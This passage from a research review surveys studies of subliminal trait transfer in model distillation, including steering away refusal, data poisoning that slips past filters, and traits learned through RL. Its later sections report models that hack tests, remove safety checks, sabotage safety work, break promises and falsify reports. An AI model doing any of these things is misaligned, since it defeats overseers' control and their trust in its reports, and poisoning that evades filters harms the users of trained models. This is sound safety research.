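The effect of strength is easier to see when the method stays fixed. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) tests five strengths of steering Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B away from refusing harmful requests. The steering suppresses refusal by adding a negative multiple of the refusal direction, which is the model's average activations on harmful prompts minus its average activations on harmless ones.

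Each teacher then answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000. The researchers kept a prompt only if the steered and unsteered answers were both coherent, so each steered student had a control that trained on the same questions. Finally, they gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests and counted how often each complied. Their transfer ratio divides the student's increase over its control by the teacher's increase over its unsteered self:

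τ = (steered teacher's student − control student) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher)

The table gives compliance rates in per cent. It leaves out the weakest steering, which changed the teachers too little for a meaningful ratio.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 τ | Qwen2.5 τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
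| −0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Qwen students became steadily more compliant as the steering grew stronger, but the Llama students hardly changed until the teacher refused almost no harmful requests. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests had a student that complied with 5%, while a Qwen teacher at 59% had a student at 25%. A researcher comparing methods on Llama at moderate strength could easily find no transfer from any of them.

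The last two rows also show a problem with matching teachers by behaviour. From one row to the next, the Qwen teacher's compliance rose by nine percentage points and its student's rose by 19. The teacher was close to its ceiling, so its score could not reflect the full effect of the steering. Two teachers that both name owls in nearly every answer may therefore differ in how much they pass on. It would be safer to match them at a moderate strength, well below 100%.

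Konig and colleagues trained one student per condition and did not test random directions, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any direction. The result for Llama's strongest setting is particularly doubtful, because 19% of that teacher's outputs on the harmful requests were degenerate. Dubiński and colleagues did test random directions in an experiment on cheating, and found that the direction of the steering mattered. They steered a Qwen teacher to cheat in a chess environment in which a model can win only by tampering with the game. Its students, trained on number lists, attempted to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of randomly steered or unsteered teachers.

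### The dispute over LoRA and the optimiser

The amount of transfer also depends on how the student is trained, and for a while it seemed possible that transfer occurred only with some training methods. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 number lists from prompted teachers. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and then declined. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats peaked at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. They concluded that LoRA was responsible for the effect.

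However, they had used the same learning rate at every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the curve and then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Under the usual scaling of LoRA updates, low ranks need higher learning rates, so the shared rate had been too low for them. With tuned rates the hump disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

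More data closed most of the gap. With 500,000 different lists, students at every rank tested acquired a strong preference for cats, as did fully fine-tuned students. Fully fine-tuned students needed a million lists to acquire a preference for dogs. Repeating a small dataset worked less well than adding new lists. High-rank students that went through 10,000 lists 40 times still showed a weaker preference than those that went through 25,800 lists twice.

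Nief and colleagues were therefore right that full fine-tuning barely transfers a prompted preference at the scale they studied, but subliminal learning does not require LoRA, as they had concluded it did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, is consistent with this. With 100,000 number lists, transfer changed little between LoRA ranks 8 and 256, and fully fine-tuned students also shifted.

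Blank and colleagues argued that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students with SGD for 4,500 steps. The preference transferred when the training data contained 100,000 different lists, but not when it repeated 10,000 lists. With a version of Adam, the preference transferred even on the repeated lists. An adaptive optimiser evidently helps when data are scarce, but transfer can occur without one.

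Feng and colleagues suggest that a low rank helps because it limits the student to simple changes. A preference for cats may be a simple change that explains a little about every list, whereas a student with more capacity can memorise the lists one by one. They tested this by penalising large weights in high-rank students. On 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student named cats in about 80% of its answers with a suitable penalty and in none without a penalty. More varied data should also help, because each new list makes memorising harder. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since their fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference from large datasets without low-rank changes.

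An earlier post by Feng reported that transfer grew with rank under log-linear selection, in which a prompted model picks examples from existing preference data. The later paper covers more datasets and finds that, wherever the trait transfers at all, low-rank students acquire it more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones. The trend among LoRA ranks is weak. These results mostly resolve the apparent conflict between the two kinds of data.

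Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so these experiments show what can happen under favourable settings. A developer would more likely choose the rate at which the model best predicts unseen lists. When the researchers chose rates that way, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank.

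Nief and colleagues also report a finding that does not depend on rank. They trained their students with Qwen's default system prompt, and the preference largely disappeared when they tested the students without it. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the default prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. When the researchers switched on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, most of the effect returned. Testing the student only in a setting different from its training would therefore have missed most of the preference.

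How well each teacher method transfers a trait depends on how the student is trained, so a claim that one method transfers better needs to specify the student's training. Feng and colleagues repeated Morgulis and Hewitt's steered experiment for three animals, with one seed. Transfer from 10,000 lists was roughly the same across LoRA ranks, and fully fine-tuned students also acquired the preferences. With full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists, then, steering the teacher with an optimised vector transfers the preference, while prompting it barely does. At low ranks with a tuned learning rate, prompted teachers also transfer strongly, so the advantage of steering is probably much smaller there.

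For the same reason, failures to transfer a prompted trait are weak evidence. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for kangaroos did not transfer to Qwen students, but Feng and colleagues transferred it with rank-1 LoRA and a higher learning rate. Preferences for leopards still did not transfer reliably. Morgulis and Hewitt acknowledge that models that seem resistant might respond to untested settings.

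### Teachers and students with different base models

The most consistent finding about number lists is that traits transfer much more strongly when teacher and student share a base model. Other copies of GPT-4.1 nano picked up its preferences from its data, but Qwen2.5 did not, which is consistent with the theorem about shared starting weights. The same limit held for a fine-tuned skill. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting Qwen teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

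The limit has exceptions, even for numbers. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers, depending on the settings. The Llama students did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. The effect on Llama was small despite the very large dataset, and the researchers ran only one seed per setting at that size. Still, the result suggests that different models share some hidden associations between numbers and animals.

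*Phantom Transfer* appears to be a much larger exception. Draganov and colleagues had teachers answer 52,000 everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. In the system prompt, they told each teacher to write with a positive attitude towards a target, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. In the user prompt, they asked for short answers. They then removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. GPT-5.1-mini, which had been told the target and how the method worked, rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer in which it detected a positive attitude even once. The answers that were kept include a temperature conversion and a three-word definition of an API.

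Students from a different model family from the teacher's acquired the attitude anyway. When asked for a favourite of the relevant kind, GPT-4.1 students trained on a Gemma 3 teacher's answers named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64% and the United Kingdom 50%. In these runs, the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data as a baseline for testing filters. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the system prompt stayed near zero.

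Readers soon doubted that the filters had removed every meaningful cue. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the post that introduced the method, suggested that different models might share subtle word associations. A commenter argued that some of the associations, such as the one between gold and Catholicism, were not very subtle. Others noticed that the data from the Stalin-loving teacher had many phrases about forging ahead and crushing dissent.

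*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that such samples could not be the whole explanation, because the attitude still transferred after an informed judge had removed anything it found suspicious. It also transferred after GPT-5.1-mini had paraphrased every answer, with GPT-4.1 students still naming Reagan in 60% of their answers and Catholicism in 44%.

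The paraphrasing result, however, seems to support the doubters. Rewriting an answer with another model should destroy most quirks in Gemma's choice of tokens while keeping the meaning. A trait that survives is more likely to spread through what the answers say, such as the teacher's choice of examples or tone. Draganov and colleagues also found that open-ended requests, such as for a story, transferred the attitude far better than factual questions did. Open-ended answers leave more room for such choices. They propose that models learn similar associations in pretraining and that the data act through these associations.

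Feng and colleagues tested the filters more directly. They listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment". About one in 200 of the published examples contained such a word. They then gave the original instructions to a newer judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rejected about half of the sampled examples with these words but only 2% of the others, so the original filter had missed cues that the newer model could detect. When they regenerated the data, filtered them with Gemini and trained new rank-1 students, these students named Catholicism about half as often as the earlier ones.

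This result comes from a single seed with Gemma students, so we do not know how much a GPT-4.1 student would have lost. The remaining half could come from fainter cues that Gemini also missed or from meaningless patterns. Either way, *Phantom Transfer* is compatible with the finding about number lists. A preference can pass between unrelated models when the text can express it, even faintly, whereas bare numbers carry it well only between models with the same base. All the strong cross-family results in *Phantom Transfer* come from prompted teachers, so they don't show whether a trait fine-tuned into a teacher would cross between families as easily.

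## Measurements inside the student: is the method inherited along with the trait?

Two students can name owls equally often for different internal reasons. A student of a steered teacher might learn to add a vector to its own activations, while a student of a prompted teacher might learn something more complicated with the same effect on its answers. The student's internals would then contain evidence of the method used to induce the trait in its teacher. Hadley and Gultepe found a difference of this kind, but Blank and colleagues found that students of prompted teachers also learn a vector.

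Both groups ran the same texts through the student and the original model and averaged the difference between the two models' activations. They then used cosine similarity to compare this average shift with a vector representing the teacher's trait. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries usually have a cosine close to 0.

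### Evidence that a prompt acts like a vector

Blank and colleagues ran the standard number-list experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, with system prompts such as "You love cats". They defined two vectors, both measured at the marker that opens the model's answer and averaged over many requests for numbers:

v_teacher = original model with the trait prompt − original model with a neutral prompt

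v_student = student with a neutral prompt − original model with a neutral prompt

The cosine between the teacher's vector and the student's shift rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps for every trait. It stayed at about 0.1 for a student whose teacher had no trait. Prompts of the form "You love X" might shift the activations in much the same way whatever X is, so the researchers also subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common. The remainders still matched when teacher and student had the same trait, and their cosine was typically near zero when the traits differed.

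Blank and colleagues also added and removed the vectors to test whether the matching directions produce the behaviour. The original model expressed the trait much more often when they added the student's vector to its activations. When they reset the student's activations along that vector to the original model's values, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the lists, with the prompt still in place, prevented nearly all of the transfer. Lists from an unprompted model steered with the teacher's vector transferred the trait.

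Blank and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each of these tests, so the results show what a well-chosen vector can do. Even so, adding the cat-loving teacher's vector to Qwen improved its predictions of that teacher's lists by only about 32% as much as the cat prompt did. The abstract in the ICML conference programme states that subliminal learning "is mediated by a single steering vector", but the full paper says "primarily mediated", which fits these results better.

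The vector account also predicts which traits should transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how often Qwen named the animal when steered with that animal's vector with how often a trained student named it, and found a correlation of 0.752. Steering never made Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but that preference transferred only when the student went through the data ten times instead of twice. The correlation is good evidence that the vector's strength matters, although both measures may also depend on how readily Qwen names a particular animal. The four failed preferences might still transfer under other training settings, as the kangaroo preference did.

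Students can also learn a vector without acquiring any recognisable trait. Blank and colleagues steered some teachers with random vectors, and the students' activations still shifted towards those vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. By this measure, a student can closely match its teacher even when no behavioural test would show any transfer.

### Teachers that learned the trait by fine-tuning

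In an appendix, Blank and colleagues repeated the tests with a fine-tuned teacher. They trained Qwen for three passes over 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats, then had it write number lists. After nine passes over those lists, the student named cats in 19.2% of its answers, less often than students of the prompted teacher did. Blank and colleagues did not match the two teachers for strength of preference, so the difference may not be due to the method.

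A single vector still accounted for much of the transfer. Students trained on lists from the original model, steered with the fine-tuned teacher's vector, acquired about half of the preference, and removing that vector from the teacher prevented transfer. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced 58% of the student's preference, and removing it from the student eliminated more than 80%. Prompting and fine-tuning the teacher therefore appear to have changed the students in similar ways, at least for one animal in one model. Blank and colleagues did not test whether an investigator could distinguish students of a prompted teacher from students of a fine-tuned one.

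Fine-tuned teachers can pass on traits that are more complex than a preference for cats and that a steering vector captures less well. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no model could have seen in pretraining. After its student trained on unrelated text, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs. A single steering vector trained directly on the task did about as well, at 39%. But when the researchers shifted every input by 0.5, so that it fell between the whole numbers used in training, the student's predictions still explained 29% of the variation, while the vector's explained only 11%.

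In letter counting, the best vector similarly fell short of the best students, with 48.8% accuracy compared with 59.8%. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training data, the students scored 11.1% and the vector scored zero. Dubiński and colleagues added each vector at one layer and only at the last token of the question, so a vector applied more widely might have done better. Their results limit the single-vector account for complicated skills but do not show that fine-tuned preferences work differently from prompted ones.

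### Evidence that students copy the kind of intervention

Hadley and Gultepe trained students of prompted and steered teachers using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, usually testing preferences for eight animals. Steering passed on the preferences slightly better than prompting in Gemma, but students of prompted Llama teachers named the target animal almost every time.

The researchers averaged each student's internal shift over all answer tokens in 512 number lists from a model without a trait, separately for each layer. They compared this shift with the vector they had used to steer the teacher, which they had built from requests such as "Tell me about cats". In cat-loving students of steered teachers, the cosine similarity peaked sharply at the layer where the researchers had added the vector to the teacher. Students of prompted teachers had no such peak and only a slight similarity in the last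 few layers, even though they preferred cats at least as strongly as the students of steered teachers did.

The researchers also checked which words each shift would make more likely if it fed directly into the model's output. For the steered Gemma student with the cat trait, the top words were all forms of "cat". For the prompted student with the same trait, they included "adorable" and "fox", but not "cat". The top words for the other prompted students had no visible connection to their animals.

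This comparison could miss a prompted student that had learned some other vector, so Hadley and Gultepe ran a second test. They froze the original model and trained only a single vector, added after a middle layer, on the number lists. The vector produced an even stronger preference than ordinary LoRA training when the lists came from steered teachers, but no reliable preference when they came from prompted teachers. They concluded that the lists contain information about the trait, the kind of intervention and, for steering, the layer.

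They propose that this happens because a model's response to a request for numbers depends partly on accidental connections in its weights. Any change in the teacher's activations would slightly alter its numbers, and a student with the same accidental connections could reproduce the change. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. On average over ten random seeds, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If meaningful associations between numbers and animals had carried the trait, noise should have weakened the transfer. The result supports their explanation, but noise might also have strengthened transfer in another way, such as by making the models more sensitive to the intervention. They acknowledge that the result does not prove that accidental connections carry traits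 in the original models.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two groups used different measurements as well as different models.

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main experiments | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Where they compared activations | Marker that opens the answer | All tokens of the answer |
| Comparison vector | Trait prompt minus neutral prompt | One animal minus the average of 55 |
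| Test of a single vector | Vector extracted from a trained student | Vector trained directly on the lists |
| Number lists | 10,000, seen twice | 30,000, seen one to three times |
| LoRA multiplier (α divided by rank) | 4 | 1 |

The choice of comparison vectors probably explains much of the conflict over cosine similarity. Hadley and Gultepe compared both steered and prompted students with the vector that had produced the steered students' training data, although no one had applied it to the prompted teachers. "You love cats" may change a model's activations quite differently from "Tell me about cats". Hadley and Gultepe's first test therefore shows that prompted students did not learn the "Tell me about" vector, which is compatible with Blank and colleagues' finding that students learn a vector derived from the prompt.

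The token position at which the student is measured may also matter. Nief and colleagues traced most of one prompted preference in Qwen to changes at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt. If prompted students generally change most at fixed positions like this one, an average over number tokens would understate the change. Blank and colleagues measured at a fixed marker, where the effect may be stronger. A steering vector added at every token should show up in both places. No one has measured the same students at both positions.

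*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* studied 30 students whose Qwen3-VL-8B teachers had been prompted to prefer one of six animals or colours. The researchers averaged each student's shift over the tokens of the conversation template and the question. Adding this vector to the original model reproduced and exceeded the change in how students represented unrelated images. When they compared each vector with the directions for 30 animals or colours, the correct direction ranked first for 23 of the 30 students. These results favour the view that prompted students learn a meaningful constant vector.

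The same experiment suggests why Hadley and Gultepe could not read the trait from their prompted students. When the researchers compared the vectors with 12,688 English words, generic words such as "awesome" ranked highest, and the trait was not in the top ten for any student. After they subtracted the vectors of students with other traits, the trait was in the top ten for 26 of the 30 students. A prompted student's shift evidently contains a large component common to many traits. Hadley and Gultepe did not subtract this component, so it may have hidden the animal.

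These differences do not explain why training a vector on prompted lists failed, because that test did not use a comparison vector. A single layer may be too restrictive. Blank and colleagues got their result in Qwen by adding the student's vector at every layer, but they added it at only one layer in Gemma, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that the vector that best predicts the numbers differs from the one that carries the preference. The prompt vector accounted for only about a third of the prompt's effect on Qwen's predictions of the lists, so a trained vector could instead fit parts of the effect that the prompt vector misses.

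The choice of model cannot explain everything either. Blank and colleagues found a vector that largely accounted for transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, which Hadley and Gultepe also used. But their Llama teacher had a preference for tigers and paraphrased ordinary text instead of continuing number lists, so the two Llama results are not directly comparable. As for training settings, Blank and colleagues obtained similar results with several LoRA ranks and multipliers, but less clear results after ten passes through the data.

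These results suggest that prompted students learn a vector that contributes to their preference, and that steered students copy their teachers' intervention more exactly. They do not establish that a single vector is enough for prompted traits in every model. Settling that would require training both kinds of student from the same model, measuring them at the same positions and comparing each with the vector for its own teacher's intervention.

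### Looking for the teacher's vector in the training data

If a dataset contains traces of the teacher's vector, an investigator might find them before training a student. Hadley and Gultepe first compared the original model's activations on lists from steered teachers and on ordinary lists, and found no sign of the animals. They then calculated gradients, which show how the activations would have to change to make the lists more probable. The gradients for each animal's dataset correlated clearly with that animal's vector in Gemma, and more weakly in Llama.

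Steering with the gradients shifted Gemma's preferences moderately towards the right animals but did not shift Llama's consistently. Neither gradients nor activations gave a usable signal for prompted datasets in either model. The signal in steered data was also too weak to identify an animal from the words that the gradient made more likely. Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably have missed the signal without the correct vectors to compare with, which a real investigator would not have.

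Blank and colleagues did find a weak signal in prompted data. They subtracted Qwen's gradient on a cat-loving teacher's lists from its gradient on ordinary lists, and the difference pointed slightly towards the teacher's vector, which was made from the prompt itself. This is compatible with the failure in Gemma and Llama, because Hadley and Gultepe looked for an effect on words and preferences instead. Prompted data may contain a trace that only someone who already knows the prompt can detect.

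A weak gradient can also mislead about how much information the data contain. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B by steering each teacher with a known vector v and training a single vector as the student. When v is small and there is plenty of data, the first training step points in the direction Fv instead of v. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's number predictions respond to a change in each direction.

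For example, suppose that v has a component of 1 in each of 100 directions. The number predictions respond with strength 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 99. The first step then has components of 1 and 0.01, and its cosine with v is only about 0.2, even with unlimited data. Further training corrects the distortion, because the component in the strong direction soon stops growing while the others catch up. After k steps, the student has recovered this share of the component in a direction with strength λ:

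1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

With a step size η of 0.5, the student recovers about 92% of each weak component after 500 steps, and its cosine with v is above 0.99.

This works well if the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities. Chen and colleagues recovered the vector almost exactly this way from a few hundred lists. Training on the sampled numbers recovered it much less accurately, even with tens of thousands of lists. Each sampled number is a noisy indication of the teacher's probabilities, and the long training that restores weak directions also amplifies the noise in them. With N sampled tokens, training to convergence leaves an error of about 1/√(λN), which in the example is ten times as large in the weak directions as in the strong one. A dataset may therefore carry a steering vector even if the first gradient is poor. Chen and colleagues tested only steered teachers, so their explanation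 does not directly account for the missing signal in prompted data.

### Turning the data back into a prompt

An investigator can also search for the prompt that best explains a dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* provides a theoretical reason why this should work for prompted teachers. If s* is the teacher's prompt, the average loss of the original model with some other prompt s is

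loss(s) = loss(s*) + KL divergence between the model's answers under s* and under s

The divergence is never negative, so with enough data and unrestricted sampling, no prompt can predict the data better than the one that produced them. Finding that prompt among all possible texts is difficult.

The researchers' method, called SALVE, starts with a soft prompt, which is 128 trainable vectors that take the place of the words in a system prompt. It adjusts these vectors to maximize the probability of the number lists, then asks the model to repeat its system prompt. It builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. A run takes about an hour and a half on one data-centre GPU, and the investigator does not need to guess the trait.

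On lists from prompted Qwen teachers, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words succeeded in seven runs, and seven other prompt-search methods failed in every run.

SALVE was much less reliable with steered teachers. The researchers steered Qwen, OLMo and Llama teachers with optimised vectors for nine animals and ran SALVE four times for each combination of model and animal. The final prompt named the right animal in only 22 of 108 runs. Some of these successes may be coincidences, because the test only checked whether the animal's name appeared. One successful prompt for a dog-loving teacher asked for a sentence containing "dog", "cat", "owner", "park" and "play". In another 36 runs, SALVE's candidates included a prompt that named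 the animal, but a different prompt predicted the lists better and was selected. The search therefore often came close to the trait, but a steering vector doesn't have to correspond to any short piece of text.

The steering was near its maximum strength, as in Morgulis and Hewitt's experiment. That should have made the steered traits easier to recover, so a difference in strength is unlikely to explain the poor results. Morgulis and Hewitt's method for recovering vectors showed the opposite pattern: it worked on steered data but not on prompted data. Each method works best when it searches for the same kind of intervention that was originally used. Trying both methods on a suspicious dataset and comparing how well their results predict the data might indicate how the teacher acquired its trait. No one has tested this on teachers of unknown origin, or established what either method would find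 if the teacher had learned its trait through RL.

SALVE also found traits that students had failed to learn. Llama students barely changed after ordinary LoRA training on 10,000 lists from prompted teachers, but SALVE still recovered prompts that named the animals. The same lists did transfer the preferences when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Both changes make training more like learning a new system prompt. However, Hadley and Gultepe got nearly complete transfer in the same Llama 3.1 8B model with ordinary LoRA. Their result could differ because they used three times as many lists or because they placed no restrictions on sampling. The SALVE experiments kept each model's default restrictions, which can exclude unlikely tokens.

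Mixing in unrelated lists weakened both SALVE and subliminal learning. In Qwen, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same proportion of biased lists as students began to prefer it. The method also worked on ordinary preference data that a prompted model had selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an AI auditor could usually identify the trait. Prompts from randomly selected data almost never revealed either trait.

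## Experiments on traits learned through reinforcement learning

The teachers in the experiments so far got their traits from a prompt, a steering vector or SFT, and a researcher chose each trait in advance. With RL, the trait depends more on the model, because RL can reinforce only behaviour that the model itself produces. RL may therefore strengthen a trait that nobody wanted, such as a habit of editing the tests that check the model's code.

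Traits learned through RL are harder to study under controlled conditions. A researcher can easily write a prompt about owls, but studying cheating learned through RL requires a task with a loophole and a model that finds it. Most studies therefore compare a model before and after RL, or RL runs with different rewards. Only a few also include a model that acquired a similar trait through SFT.

### Broad misalignment from SFT and from RL

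Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teachers showed emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misaligned in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced emergent misalignment with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

For SFT, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Copies of GPT-4o were then fine-tuned on either the correct or the incorrect answers. The RL experiments used o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second language model graded its answers on health, law, car maintenance and coding, and in half of the runs this grader rewarded bad answers. All the models were tested on 44 unrelated questions, such as what they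 would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both SFT on incorrect answers and RL that rewarded them produced broad misalignment.

The RL result is more surprising because SFT gives the model complete examples of bad advice, while RL gives it only a single number for each answer, which is too little information to describe a new malicious character. Wang and colleagues think the reward strengthens a character the model already learned in pretraining. The models' written reasoning supports this. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, but after RL that rewarded bad advice, it sometimes adopted other roles, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy persona".

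Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many directions, called features, of which only a few are active on any given text. One feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined with the tool. Adding this "toxic persona" direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Steering previously aligned models with a single feature raised their misalignment to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring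 stories about villains and domination.

All these internal measurements come from models trained with SFT, while the evidence of a persona in the RL models comes from what they wrote. SFT and RL may well strengthen the same features, but showing this would require measuring both kinds of model with the same tool.

The starting model mattered more in the RL experiments than in the SFT ones. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on "helpful-only" models, which had not received the usual safety training. These models were about as misaligned as the safety-trained ones after SFT, but substantially more misaligned than them after RL. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it trains on its own answers. The growth equations also predict this, because a rare behaviour slows RL far more than SFT. However, the SFT experiments used GPT-4o and the RL experiments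 used o3-mini, so some of the difference between the methods could come from the models.

Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment that a GPT-4o model had learned from SFT on insecure code. Wang and colleagues did not try this on their RL models, so the experiment does not show whether misalignment learned through RL is harder to remove.

### Side effects of reward hacking

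Reward hacking is a more realistic source of misalignment than a grader that rewards bad advice. A model that reward hacks exploits a flaw in its reward function instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues studied two models that cheated on coding problems, one that had learned to cheat through SFT and one that had learned through RL.

One model, GPT-4o, was fine-tuned on 6,000 synthetic solutions that modified or skipped the tests or hard-coded the expected results. The other, from the o3-mini family, discovered cheating on its own during RL because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of RL, it tried to cheat on about 80% of problems, while a control model trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

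Neither cheating model gave any misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but both showed mostly similar side effects in narrower tests. Compared with their controls, both were more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool they did not have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. Only the SFT model invented more facts about events after its training data ended. This difference may be unrelated to the training method, since the two had different base models and learned from different examples of cheating. Still, this is one of the closest available comparisons of the same habit learned through SFT and RL.

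*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a wider effect. As Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the Anthropic team first trained models on factual information about reward hacks, then ran RL in environments where hacking worked. The models reliably learned to hack, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work. The timing is evidence that learning to hack caused the other changes, because there would be no reason to expect a general effect of long RL to appear just then.

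This trait came from both text and RL. In the first stage, the models read text about hacks, and RL then made hacking common. Without that text, a model might have taken much longer to find those hacks, or might have found different ones.

The broader misalignment was weaker when the prompt permitted hacking during RL, a use of inoculation prompting. A hack still earns reward under such a prompt, but the model is no longer disobeying its instructions when it hacks. Training is therefore less likely to teach the model that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules. If this explanation is right, two RL runs that reward the same behaviour can produce different traits because their prompts differ.

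### Do models learn to side with the grader?

A model that hacks its tests may have learned one specific hack, or it may have a general tendency to do whatever earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests without ever reasoning about reward, which would be reward hacking without reward-seeking.

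Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because most graders reward what developers want. In the full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which OpenAI's automated grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is a coding style, the measure is

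grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party does not − rate of f when their preferences are swapped

A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, so copying the documents would not produce a gap.

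Højmark and colleagues added the second party after a simpler version failed. They had trained test models to please a particular party, then taught them the preferences of only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too. Giving the two parties explicitly opposed preferences rules out that inference. The researchers also used synthetic documents instead of prompts, because a model may recognise a statement about graders in its prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

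They applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the rise does not look like a general increase in how strongly the model responds to documents about authorities. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but uncertain on two of the other main tests.

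The results on honesty are more worrying. In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

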